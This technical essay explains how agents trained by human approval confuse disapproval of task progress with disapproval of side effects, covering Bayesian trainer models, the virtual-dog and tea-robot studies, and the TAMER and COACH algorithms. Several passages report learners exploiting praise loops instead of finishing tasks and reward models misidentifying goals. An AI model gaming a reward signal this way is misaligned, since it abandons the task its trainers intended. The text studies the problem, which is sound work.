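# Telling disapproval of task performance from disapproval of side effects

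## Why one disapproval can have two meanings

People can train a robot or a software agent by watching it work and approving or disapproving of its actions. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that it takes the approved kinds of action more often. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) call this evaluative feedback in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. It is appealing because it demands little of the trainer, who can often recognise good work without being able to do the job or write a formula for success at it.

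An approval signal is a person's positive or negative judgement of something the agent did or proposes to do. A trainer may press the "bad" button because the agent is slow or has misunderstood the task, or because it is doing the task well but ruining the carpet. The agent receives the same signal in both cases, even though each calls for a different change.

### Tasks, policies and side effects

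Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. The process consists of states (the positions of a robot and a box, say), the actions open to the agent, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward, which is a number that the agent receives at each step. "Markov" refers to an assumption: the next state depends on the present state and action alone, however the agent got there. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy:

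V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ for the second and so on, E is the average over chance events, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Solving the process means finding a policy with the highest value. Task reward is the number that measures only progress on the assigned task.

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, define a negative side effect as an undesirable effect of an agent's actions that occurs in addition to the intended effects and is missing from the agent's model. Such omissions are hard to prevent because designers model what the task requires, and the world contains much more. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) collected examples in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of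 AI Systems*. A self-driving car that minimises travel time drives fast through a puddle and soaks people beside the road. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing them around the house. The objective is not always at fault. In Boston, self-driving cars that correctly avoided obstacles stopped for seagulls that would not move, because the cars' model did not include the fact that edging forward startles birds.

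Some side effects are avoidable, meaning that at least one policy completes the task with no chance of causing them. Others are unavoidable, such as crossing a rug when rugs cover the whole floor. The agent's model omits these effects, so the agent can't discover them by planning alone. It has to learn about them from an outside source, often a person who objects.

### A box, a rug and three routes

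The 2022 paper tests its methods on a robot that pushes a box to a goal across a 15-by-15 grid as fast as it can. Each action takes one unit of time. Pushing the box over one kind of surface has a severe side effect, with a penalty of 10, and pushing it over another kind has a mild one, with a penalty of 5. The robot's original model includes neither penalty. To keep the arithmetic simple, this section uses a smaller version with three invented routes and counts each penalty once per trip.

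| Route | Surface | Steps | Side-effect penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a delicate rug | 10 | 10 |
| B | a sturdier rug | 14 | 5 |
| C | bare floor | 16 | 0 |

With a task reward of −1 per step and no discounting, the starting state is worth −10 if the robot takes route A, −14 if it takes B and −16 if it takes C, so a robot that knows only its task takes A.

The last column is a second objective, and a designer has to decide how to combine it with the first. A weighted sum adds task reward and side-effect penalty into one score at a fixed exchange rate, such as one step for each point of penalty. A constraint limits the expected penalty, and the agent does the task as well as it can within that limit. A lexicographic ordering ranks the two objectives, so the agent improves the lower one only as far as it can without worsening the higher one. The designer may allow a stated loss on the higher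 objective, known as slack, so that the agent can improve the lower one further. The constraint and the ranking both require the two columns to be separate, but a weighted sum doesn't, since an agent could learn the total without learning its parts.

### Which cases decide between the readings

Suppose now that the robot has no penalty column and must learn from a trainer's signals. The trainer might judge each move by whether it brought the box nearer the goal, whether the box was on a rug, or both. A task-only trainer disapproves of poor progress and ignores rugs. A rug-only trainer disapproves whenever the box is on a rug, regardless of progress. An either-fault trainer disapproves of a move with either fault.

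| | Box on a rug | Box off the rug |
|---|---|---|
| **Good progress** | Rug-only and either-fault disapprove; task-only approves | All three approve |
| **Poor progress** | All three disapprove | Task-only and either-fault disapprove; rug-only approves |

At the start, the robot doesn't know which trainer it has, so it gives each of the three a probability of one third. Suppose trainers send the wrong signal one time in ten by mistake. A trainer who objects to a move then signals disapproval with probability 0.9, and a trainer who doesn't object does so with probability 0.1. Using Bayes' rule, the robot multiplies each trainer's probability by the chance that this trainer would have sent the signal it received, then rescales the three products to add up to one.

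If the first signal is a disapproval of a poor move on the rug, all three products are 1/3 × 0.9, and rescaling gives each possible trainer a probability of one third again. The robot has learned nothing about which trainer it has, and a thousand more disapprovals of the same kind would not change that.

Next the robot makes a good move on the rug, and the trainer disapproves again. The weights are now 0.1 for the task-only trainer and 0.9 each for the rug-only and either-fault trainers. They sum to 1.9, so the probabilities become about 0.05, 0.47 and 0.47. The robot can be fairly sure that the trainer minds the rug, but it still cannot tell whether the trainer also cares about progress. More good moves on the rug will not help, because the rug-only and either-fault trainers respond to them in the same way.

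The response to a poor move off the rug helps separate the rug-only trainer from the either-fault trainer. If that move also draws a disapproval, the weights are 0.1 × 0.9 for task-only, 0.9 × 0.1 for rug-only and 0.9 × 0.9 for either-fault, which normalize to about 0.09, 0.09 and 0.82. (The task-only trainer becomes slightly more likely than before because it would also have disapproved of this move.) An approval would instead have put the rug-only trainer at 0.89.

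An error rate like the 10 per cent here accounts for mistaken feedback, but not for uncertainty about what a correct disapproval refers to. Zhang and colleagues describe a method named Advise that has a parameter, C, for the probability that the trainer evaluates an action correctly. C is 0.5 for someone who presses buttons at random and 1 for a flawless teacher. If an action has collected Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the method puts the probability that the action is good at C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ). With C at 0.9, one net disapproval brings that probability down to 0.1, and two bring it to about 0.01. Repeated disapproval quickly raises confidence that the move was bad without showing what was bad about it. The trainer who objected to a poor move on the rug evaluated it correctly, so allowing for trainer error doesn't clarify the objection.

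Part of the difficulty is that a single judgement carries too little information. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* that a yes-or-no judgement conveys at most one bit. Identifying one of three equally likely trainers takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so even a trainer who never made a mistake would have to give two judgements.

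The ambiguity comes mostly from gaps in the training data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, borrow a condition from causal inference called positivity, which requires every combination of the relevant factors to have some chance of appearing in the data. If two factors always occur together, no method can separate their effects, however many examples there are. Hwang and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that should learn to pick up a box big enough for toys. In every training example, the person prefers a large red box to a small blue one. A model that has learned to prefer red fits all these answers, but it may then choose a small red box over a large blue one. Both papers deal with comparisons between two pieces of behaviour or text, whereas the box-pushing trainer judges one move at a time, but in both settings the data lacks the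 combinations needed to tell the factors apart.

### Why the agent may never reach the deciding cases

An agent collects signals mostly where its own policy takes it. The robot given only its task follows route A and makes good progress all the way, so it gets signals only from the top row of the table. It will learn that someone minds the rug. Before it switches to route C, it also needs to learn whether that person would object to a slow detour over bare floor, which is the bottom-right cell. It has no reason to try such a detour, because moves that take the box no nearer the goal are bad under its task reward.

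A clumsier robot can have more trouble telling the two meanings apart. Suppose the box slides well on bare floor but catches on the rug. All the good moves then happen off the rug and all the poor ones on it, so every signal comes from the two cells where the three trainers agree. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) mentions a well-known case of this kind from the video game CoinRun, in which the coin always lies to the right. Agents trained there can mistake "run to the right" for the goal, because it always coincided with "get the coin" in training.

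Random exploration is the usual remedy, but it solves only part of the problem. Saisubramanian and colleagues let their agents try a random action with probability 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 at each step. Even at 0.9, the agent stayed mostly in the region around its original policy, and the three settings performed similarly. Asking about randomly chosen states and actions covered a much wider region. The researchers note that the narrow region was often enough, because the task passes through those states. However, their exploring agents were penalized only for side effects, so they only had to distinguish the columns of the table. An agent whose signal mixes both kinds of disapproval also has to vary the quality of its work in each place.

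Asking people about proposed moves is one way around this problem, and it doesn't require dirtying a rug. But the same paper acknowledges that people may find it hard to judge a single move without the behaviour around it.

Misunderstanding cases that never arise is harmless only while the robot stays on the same path, and training on the learned reward tends to change the path. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) fitted reward models to 52,326 comparisons in each of three simulated robot tasks, then trained a policy on each model. In one task, the robot had to bring a spoon to a patient's mouth. The model ranked 97.6 per cent of unseen test pairs correctly. But nearly all the trajectories behind those comparisons approached the face from the front, so a score for moving further forward fitted them about as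 well as a score for being close to the mouth. The policy trained on that reward moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it. It succeeded 60 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for a policy trained on the true reward. In a task of scratching an itch, the figures were 1 per cent and 97 per cent. The comparisons came from a known reward function rather than from people, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but not how often human trainers cause it. It does show that a good fit to past feedback is weak evidence that the agent has interpreted the feedback correctly.

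### Two kinds of misattribution

Misattribution is treating disapproval of a side effect as disapproval of task progress, or the reverse. The two errors spoil behaviour in different ways.

If a trainer objects to the robot crossing the rug, and the robot takes this as disapproval of how it did the task, it lowers its estimate of going straight towards the goal, even though that was the right way to do the task. If the owner later sends the rug to be cleaned, the 10-step route A becomes harmless, but the robot still takes the 16-step route because it has learned to avoid the direct approach rather than the rug.

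In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) describe an error of this kind in a robot arm that carries objects near people. A woman pushes the arm because she wants it further from her body. The robot's objective includes distance from the table but not from people. Because the push also changes the arm's height, the robot learns to move closer to the table. They argue that keeping track of uncertainty doesn't prevent this error, because the robot only compares its hypotheses with each other and never considers that all of them may be wrong. The Bayes calculation above has the same weakness. If the trainer is objecting to the noise, the three probabilities will still add up to one, even though all three hypotheses are wrong.

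They addressed this by checking whether the push was an efficient way to produce the change the robot noticed. Someone who wants the arm lower pushes it down. If the push goes mostly sideways, it was probably meant to correct something else, so the robot learns little from it. In a study with 12 participants, the check reduced the gap between the actual and ideal trajectories when the person was correcting something outside the robot's model, and made no detectable difference when the correction fell within the model. The check relies on the push's direction and force, which a disapproval doesn't have.

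A missing feature can also remove the columns of the table. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the surface type from what their box-pushing agent could use, leaving only whether it was pushing the box, it learned less well. The agent could not distinguish pushing the box on the rug from pushing it on bare floor, so approvals of one contradicted disapprovals of the other.

The robot can also make the opposite error. It takes route C and dawdles, the trainer disapproves of the dawdling, and the robot attributes the disapproval to a side effect. Suppose it gives crossing the bare floor a penalty of 10, following the 2022 paper's practice of giving a disapproved action the largest penalty in the problem. Route C now seems to take 16 steps and incur 10 penalty points. Route B, at 14 steps and 5 points, looks better on both counts, so the robot drags the box over the sturdier rug to protect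 a floor that was not at risk. One of the feedback methods in that paper always carries a similar risk, because the agent compares a person's demonstration with its own policy and treats every difference as evidence of a side effect, although the person may only have picked another of several acceptable moves.

An agent's response to a bare error signal also depends on how much weight the signal gets. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) tested this by including signals from a human observer's brain in the reward. A moderate weight of 0.3 gave the highest success rate. At 0.5, the agent had the fewest collisions but also the lowest success rate, which the paper attributes to excessive caution. Misattribution is one possible cause, but a trade-off between safety and success would produce the same figures.

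Mistaken avoidance also tends to last, because it cuts off the evidence against it. A robot that wrongly thinks a floor is forbidden stays off it and never learns otherwise, whereas driving over a rug it wrongly thinks harmless would draw disapproval and correct the mistake. Psychologists and economists call this asymmetry the hot stove effect. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the effect can arise when a learner merely samples an option less often, without avoiding it entirely. In Denrell's example, an option pays zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the first average was positive and once more if it was negative. The expected final average is −0.141, and about 59 per cent of learners end up below zero, even though they all compute the average correctly.

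Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, call the result a learning trap, meaning a false belief that persists through extensive experience. Liquin and Gopnik (2021), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, created such a trap in a game with the same two-by-two structure as the rug problem. Objects varied in pattern and colour. Three of the four combinations earned a star and the fourth lost the player two stars. A player who put an object away instead of trying it learned nothing about it. Over 16 trials, 42 adults tried only 59 per cent of the harmless objects. By the end, 10 per cent of them had learned the true rule, while 69 per cent had settled on a rule based on one feature, such as that all white objects were bad.

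In a companion study, 70 per cent of children aged four to seven found the true rule, excluding 31 children whose answers contradicted what they had seen. In a later experiment, adults given the sort of evidence that children gather learned as children do, so the trap seems to come much more from what people try than from how they reason. Trying things did reduce players' rewards. The children finished with 9.4 stickers on average and the adults with 9.6 stars, while a player who knew the rule from the start could have reached 16.

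Current AI agents make similar errors. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) had language-model agents play text games with hidden rules. In a game about combining ingredients into gems, after one combination failed, an agent built on Claude Opus 5 wrote itself an instruction to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. Weaker models sometimes changed several things at once and could not tell which change had mattered. These are individual cases from the game logs, not rates, and the logs also contain counterexamples. In a game about serving dishes to a king, who accepts or rejects each one, the model Kimi K3 used every response to decide which property of the food to test next.

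## How people use a single approval signal

The box-pushing robot began by assigning equal probability, without evidence, to three kinds of trainer: one who disapproves only of poor progress, one who disapproves only of what happens to the rug, and one who disapproves of either. Experiments with human trainers suggest a better starting point. They also show that people use the signal in ways none of these three trainers would, such as to hint at the next move or to give encouragement.

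In the experiment closest to the rug problem, from *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues asked people to train a virtual dog to walk into a house by a path while staying out of the garden. The yard is a three-by-three grid, with the dog starting in the bottom left corner and the house in the top right. The path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are garden. The trainer uses the same slider to respond when the dog turns back on the path, which fails the task without harming anything, and when it tramples the garden by cutting through.

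The match with the rug problem is imperfect. The instructions mentioned the garden, so staying out of it was part of the task, whereas a negative side effect is by definition missing from the agent's model of the task. The trainers also knew about the harm in advance, but a robot's owner might notice this kind of harm only after the damage is done.

### Praise as a treat and praise as a message

Ho and colleagues defined two kinds of learner to study how trainers expect a learner to interpret their feedback. A reward-maximising learner tries to collect as much positive feedback as it can. It values each action by the usual discounted sum of rewards, with the trainer's feedback in place of task reward.

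An action-signalling learner treats each response as a judgment of whether its action was correct. It assumes that the trainer has a target policy in mind and uses Bayes' rule to estimate how likely each candidate policy is, much as the box-pushing robot did with its candidate trainers. It then takes the action most likely to be correct.

The two learners behave alike when the lesson is to press one lever once, but they can behave differently when the dog can walk in circles. Suppose a trainer praises each correct step (+0.5), scolds each wrong one (−0.5) and gives treats at the door (+1). The dog can go up, up and right along the path, then down into the garden, down again, and left to where it started. The first three steps are correct, the next two are wrong, and the last is correct because it takes the dog out of the garden. One lap earns 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = +1, and the dog can repeat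 it. With a discount factor of 0.99, endless laps are worth about 17, while going straight home is worth about 2.5.

A loop like this, which returns the learner to its starting point with a net gain in reward, is a positive reward cycle. The reward-maximising dog keeps repeating it. The action-signalling dog goes home, because it takes repeated praise for a step only as confirmation that the step was correct.

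Trainers who think of praise as a reward should therefore avoid creating such loops, either by praising intermediate steps less or by punishing wrong steps more, but those who think of it as a message have no reason to do so.

### What 39 trainers did with one slider

In Experiment 1a, Ho and colleagues analysed the responses of 39 people recruited online. Each person watched 24 dogs of different colours each make one move, covering every possible move in the yard. After each move, the person set a slider that ran from a mild shock to a few treats, with scolding, doing nothing and praise marked in between. The moves came in random order, and no dog started where the previous one had finished, so that people would not see the moves as one continuous walk.

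Afterwards, the participants said whether a dog would prefer various mixtures of punishment and reward to nothing. The researchers counted a loop that crossed the garden as a positive reward cycle only if that participant's answers implied that the dog would prefer the loop's mixture to nothing. Of the 39 participants, 36 created at least one positive reward cycle. On the six-step lap described above, the rewards and punishments added up to +1.20 on average.

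The type of reward made no detectable difference. In a follow-up with 80 people, half could use only physical responses (a shock, a tap, a rub or a biscuit) and half only spoken ones. Positive cycles appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people in the first group and 35 of the 40 in the second.

For the rug problem, the differences between trainers matter more than this average tendency. The researchers represented each person as a list of 22 numbers, one for each move that didn't start from the house, and grouped people whose lists were similar. Fifteen people formed a group whose average closely matched action-signalling, which means rewarding correct steps and punishing incorrect ones. A second group of sixteen rewarded the dog for being on a permitted tile and punished it for being on a forbidden one, whichever way it was heading. The other eight fell into smaller groups.

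| The dog's move | Trainers who mark steps (15) | Trainers who mark tiles (16) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward along the path | Approve | Approve |
| Back along the path | Disapprove | Approve |
| From the path into the garden | Disapprove | Disapprove |

People who mark steps resemble the either-fault trainer from the box-pushing example, and people who mark tiles resemble the rug-only trainer. Neither large group resembles the task-only trainer, which is unsurprising because the instructions told everyone to protect the garden.

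The informative row is the middle one, which corresponds to poor progress with the box off the rug. Of the 31 people in the two large groups, 15 mark steps and 16 mark tiles, and these numbers give the starting odds. If trainers send the wrong signal one time in ten, as assumed earlier, then disapproval of a step back along the path gives weights of 15 × 0.9 for marking steps and 16 × 0.1 for marking tiles. The probability that the trainer marks steps therefore rises from 0.48 to 0.89. Disapproval of a step into the garden does not change the odds.

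Confusing the two kinds of trainer leads to the two kinds of misattribution. A robot that treats its trainer as marking steps, when the trainer is marking tiles, will get approval for wandering on the bare floor and learn that wandering is how to do the job. The opposite assumption leads to the earlier mistake of avoiding a harmless floor.

The group sizes call for some caution, because a clustering procedure produces groups whether or not people fall into natural types. Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), had already analysed the same 39 people with a different measure of similarity and got groups of 17, 17 and 5. Both methods gave an even split, although some people changed groups. Only one of the 39 gave feedback that fitted the reward-maximising pattern.

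Neither learner model had predicted the behavior of the people who marked tiles. Most of them probably understood the assignment, since 11 of the 16 had mentioned getting to the house when they described it beforehand. Ho and colleagues offer two other explanations. These trainers may have been teaching in stages, with "stay on the path" as the first lesson, or they may have assumed that the dog could tell path from garden and tried to use that knowledge. If the first explanation is right, the same trainers would start objecting to backward steps once the dog had learned to keep off the garden, so an agent would be wrong to settle early on one interpretation of its trainer.

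### Whether trainers adjust to the learner

In Experiment 1a, trainer and dog had no shared history. In Experiment 2a, 37 people trained a single dog for eight days. The dog was scripted to improve regardless of feedback, and the trainers' daily ratings of its ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability. They gave less praise for correct steps as the dog got better. On the last day, the dog walked the six-step lap, and the average total feedback for the lap was still positive, at +0.67. In Experiment 2b, 41 people trained a dog for longer, with seven days of perfect performance before the lap. The average total was +0.19, statistically indistinguishable from zero, although correct steps along the path still earned praise.

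The rating a person gives an action depends partly on how the learner has been doing. A trainer may praise a dog less on day eight only because the dog should know the action by now. An agent that treated each rating as a measure of the action alone would conclude that the action had become worse. If it were also checking for side effects, it might look for one to explain the drop.

Experiment 3 let the learners respond to the feedback. It had three versions with 180 participants each, and every participant trained one of six learning algorithms for ten days. Four algorithms were reward-maximising and two were action-signalling. The first version used dogs that sometimes explored at random, and the second used dogs that never did. The third replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy who tracked mud into the house. He had to reach the bathroom along a wooden floor without stepping on the white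 carpet.

People taught all six kinds of learner to stay on the path. In the version without random exploration, the odds that a reward-maximising dog was on a path tile in the last four days were about 27 to 1. But reward-maximising learners often failed to go into the house and instead paced along the path collecting praise. Participants were much more successful at teaching the whole task to action-signalling learners. Learners could therefore learn to avoid harm whether they treated approval as a reward or as a signal about their actions, but learning the task depended on treating it as a signal.

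Simulated trainers taught all six algorithms, including the reward-maximising ones, by rewarding only arrival at the house and punishing steps into the garden or back along the path. The human trainers didn't switch to anything like this. They praised intermediate steps at least as much when the learner was exploiting that praise, and in the first version they gave slightly more of it to learners that could plan ahead, which were the best at exploiting it.

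Ho and colleagues conclude that people are strongly biased towards using feedback as communication. The results rule out the idea that trainers skilfully manage a system of incentives, but they are weaker evidence of what trainers intend. The researchers note that positive reward cycles are a common mistake even among people who understand reinforcement learning, so some participants may not have seen why the dog was pacing. The learners were also all virtual, and every experiment used the same small yard.

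An earlier paper, *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017), gives a reason to expect communication anyway. It describes a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences, and who goes on writing them after the mentor has stopped reading the work. If praise were only a reward, the habit should fade once the praise ended. It lasts because the student took the praise as information about good writing. To learn from praise in this way, the student has to know what it was for. In the 2019 paper, the researchers mention a proposal that other animals seldom teach by reward and punishment partly because the recipient often can't tell what a reward or punishment was for. They suggest that humans solve this problem by reasoning about the teacher's goals. The artificial learners in these experiments could infer which action the trainer wanted, but not why.

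### Hints and encouragement in the same signal

The dog's trainers were responding to past moves, but people also use a reward signal to comment on moves that haven't happened yet. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people train a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The trainers dragged the mouse up to send a positive message and down to send a negative one. If they clicked on an object first, the message was supposed to be about that object. The instructions described all these messages as feedback, and the learning algorithm treated them all as ordinary rewards for the current situation, even when the trainer had clicked on an object.

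Many participants used object messages as instructions. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or an empty baking tray while it was sitting on the shelf. Nothing the robot had just done could have earned that reward, so it must have meant something like "use this next". For eight people, fewer than half of their object messages were about the object the robot had last used. An algorithm that treats such an instruction as feedback on the previous action learns something false, even if the trainer gave it for a sensible reason.

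People also gave more positive than negative feedback, with positive messages making up 69.8 per cent of a person's total on average. Most people did this even in the first quarter of training, well before the robot was getting much right. Some said in interviews that they thought the robot would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may instead have given up on negative messages because the robot showed no immediate reaction to them. Either habit makes missing disapproval hard to interpret. A trainer who says nothing about a scuffed rug may not mind it, may be trying to encourage the robot, or may have concluded that complaining doesn't work.

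The object click came closer than anything else in the dog experiments to letting trainers say what they were judging. The algorithm ignored these clicks. Many participants tried them early on and then stopped, and several reported that clicking "did not seem to be working". Trainers who are asked for reasons will presumably stop giving them unless they can see that their answers have some effect.

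In response, *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz and Breazeal) proposed giving the trainer separate channels for feedback, guidance and motivation. In the revised game, the trainer could right-click an object to tell the robot to choose its next action from those involving that object, and still used the ordinary reward to judge what the robot had just done. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2006) reported that this change significantly improved several measures of learning in a second user study. That result doesn't isolate the benefit of keeping guidance out of the reward signal, because the guidance channel also gave the robot useful information it couldn't receive before.

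The motivation channel is a cleaner test because general encouragement contains no information about what the robot should do. *Teachable robots* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2008) continued this line of work and found that people who had a separate button for encouragement put less encouragement into the evaluation signal. None of the three channels was for side effects, so we can infer only by analogy that a separate button for damage would reduce how much disapproval of damage people put into their judgements of task progress.

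People can also use negative feedback to ask a robot to undo something. In her doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz (2006) tested a version of the robot that responded to negative feedback by reversing its last action when possible, for instance by putting down an object it had just picked up. She found that treating positive and negative feedback differently in this way could make learning more efficient and robust. Reversal suits a wrong step in a recipe, but it would work less well after the robot has dragged a box across a delicate rug, because dragging the box back would damage the rug again.

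### Asking about progress alone

Researchers can also find out what an ordinary rating reflects by asking a second group of people a narrower question about the same behaviour. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) did this in *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, using recordings of a robot making tea. One group of 18 people rated the robot's performance from 0 to 100 as each recording played. Another 18 watched the same recordings and said how much of the task was complete, also from 0 to 100. The average ratings at the end were as follows:

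| What the robot did | Progress | Ordinary rating |
|---|---|---|
| Made no mistakes | 91.5 | 95.1 |
| Dropped the cup onto the table instead of placing it | 89.0 | 62.7 |
| Missed the stirrer and stirred with nothing | 61.3 | 23.1 |
| Missed the stirrer, then went back for it | 94.1 | 82.0 |
| Dropped the cup at the beginning and failed | 23.4 | 91.0 |

The second row is the closest to a side effect, because the robot handled the cup badly but still made the tea. The ordinary rating was 32 points lower than for the perfect run, while the progress rating hardly changed. The last row is odder, because the ordinary rating finished high although the robot failed. Raters may have judged the latest movements, which looked fine, instead of the whole attempt.

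People also agreed more about progress than about the ordinary rating. For the badly placed cup, the average standard deviation between raters was 16.1 points for progress and 22.5 for the ordinary rating. For the outright failure, it was 15.6 and 28.3. The two recordings with the missed stirrer showed the same pattern, but the differences narrowly missed statistical significance. In a second setting, passers-by in a university building steered a robot arm to put a topping on ice cream and then rated a replay of their own attempt on both scales. The spread was 11.6 points for progress and 25.5 for the ordinary rating. Each person rated a different attempt, so the spread includes differences in quality as well as in judgement.

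In a separate comparison on simpler tasks, people reported no more effort when answering the narrower question about progress, and they took about as long (22 minutes compared with 23). Yu and colleagues did not train a robot on the two kinds of rating, so their study doesn't show whether the more consistent signal also produces better behaviour.

The gap between the progress rating and the ordinary rating includes displeasure of any kind, so it can't be treated as disapproval of side effects alone. The gap is 26 points for the dropped cup, but it is 38 points for the robot that stirred with nothing, a task fault that damaged nothing. Separating the two kinds of disapproval would require asking the trainers, and none of these experiments did. The cake and tea studies never had people sort their disapprovals into task faults and side effects. When a participant scolded the dog for stepping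 off the path, Ho and colleagues did not ask whether it was for going the wrong way or for trampling the garden.

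## The case for learning one reward from one signal

The trainer's reasons matter less if the robot can behave well without knowing them. Suppose the robot pushes the same box past the same rugs every day for the same owner. It only has to choose a route, and one number per route may be enough for that. Single-channel learning relies on this idea. The agent fits one reward or policy to the approval signals and keeps no record of what each judgement was about. Two well-known algorithms, TAMER and COACH, do this in different ways.

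### TAMER predicts the trainer's signal

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. The agent has no task reward. It learns a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the signal that the trainer would give for action a in state s, by repeating a short loop:

1. Collect any signal that the trainer has sent since the last step.
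2. If there is one, subtract the predicted signal from it and adjust the model to reduce this error.
3. Predict the trainer's signal for each action available now.
4. Take the action with the highest prediction.

If the trainer sends nothing, the agent skips the update, because the trainer may be satisfied or have stopped watching. When actions come too fast for a person to judge each one, the agent spreads each signal over the last few actions, using typical human reaction times to estimate which one the trainer meant.

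A TAMER agent looks only one step ahead, which Knox and Stone justify by pointing out that the trainer has already considered the later consequences. An owner who sees the robot turn towards the rug can disapprove at once, so the robot doesn't have to work out that the turn leads to damage. The robot also has no reason to walk in circles collecting praise, as the reward-maximising dogs did.

The effect of a disapproval caused by a rug depends on the model's features. Suppose there are two, "good progress" and "rug", each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent. The model predicts the trainer's signal by adding the weights of the features present, and both weights start at zero. The robot makes good progress while on the rug, and the trainer sends −1. The error is −1, so with a step size of 0.5 both weights fall to −0.5, and the model now predicts as much disapproval for good progress as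 for the rug.

Next the robot makes a good move on bare floor and the trainer sends +1. The model had predicted −0.5, so the error is 1.5 and the progress weight rises by 0.75, to 0.25. The rug weight stays at −0.5 because there was no rug. The model now predicts 0.25 for a good move on the floor and −0.25 for a good move on the rug, so the robot chooses the floor. If the two signals keep alternating, the weights approach +1 for progress and −2 for the rug. The contrast between the two moves separated the causes without the trainer explaining either signal, but the robot had to make both moves and have a feature for the rug.

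### COACH compares an action with the agent's usual behaviour

TAMER assumes that a given action in a given state deserves the same signal regardless of the agent's recent behaviour. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this assumption in a setting close to the rug problem. People recruited online trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green cells. The researchers scripted the dog's behaviour so that on its first two walks it either cut straight through the green, took a roundabout route that avoided it, or took the shortest permitted route. On the third walk, every dog took the roundabout route. The researchers compared the feedback people gave, on a scale from −50 to 50, for the first step of that walk.

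| First two walks | Average response to the same step |
|---|---|
| Straight through the green | +9.8 |
| Roundabout route | −18.3 |
| Shortest permitted route | −10.8 |

People tended to approve of the step when the dog had previously trampled the green, and to disapprove of it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore model a person's signal as the advantage of an action, which is how much better or worse it is than the agent's current policy π:

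A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

V^π(s) is the value of the state, as before, and Q^π(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a now and follows π afterwards. Suppose the box's owner minds one point of side-effect penalty as much as one extra step. The three routes then have values of −20 for A, −19 for B and −16 for C. If the robot always takes route A, switching to B has an advantage of +1, and the owner should approve even though the box still crosses a rug. If the robot always takes route C, switching to B has an advantage of −3, and the owner should disapprove. The owner's approval of route B therefore doesn't mean that the sturdier rug is safe to cross.

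The model doesn't fit the dog experiment exactly. If a dog always takes the roundabout route, its next roundabout step has an advantage of zero, yet people gave that step −18.3. They may have been comparing the dog's behaviour with what they wanted it to do as well as with what it had done before.

COACH, or Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, uses the trainer's signal in place of the advantage in a standard rule for adjusting a policy:

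Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The numbers θ determine the policy, α is the step size and f is the signal. The gradient ∇π is the direction of change in θ that makes the action more likely, so approval raises the action's probability and disapproval lowers it. Dividing by π(s, a) offsets the fact that the agent tries some actions more often than others. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes a later version in which f can only be −1, 0 or 1, so the signal gives the direction of the change but not its size.

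Suppose the robot starts with an equal chance of taking each route, and the owner disapproves of A because of the rug. If the policy has one adjustable score per route and converts the scores to probabilities with softmax, an update with step size 0.5 cuts the probability of A from 33 to 23 per cent and raises B and C to 38 per cent each. The robot's only record of the objection is the lower chance of taking A. It has no estimate of how bad the rug is or how good the progress was.

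MacGlashan and colleagues also used COACH to train a wheeled robot in five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in under two minutes. The trainer was one of the researchers, so a first-time user might take longer. They also found that TAMER can lose a behaviour it has learned. They gave a TAMER robot many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, and later a single reward for the same behaviour. The weaker signal lowered the predicted reward for staying below that for moving, so the robot drove off. Under COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely, so owners can praise the robot less as it improves without discouraging the behaviour.

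### Why the total may be enough

Both algorithms leave the trainer to weigh the task against the damage. An owner who watches the robot clip a rug to save time knows whether the saving was worth it, and a single approval includes that judgement. If the robot learned task reward and side-effect penalty separately, a designer would have to decide how much to weigh damage against the task, or set a limit on damage, before the robot could act, and might choose badly. The dog experiment gives some support for trusting the trainer, since people approved of a slower route when it replaced trampling. But the high ratings for the tea-making robot that failed suggest that not every judgement covers the whole job.

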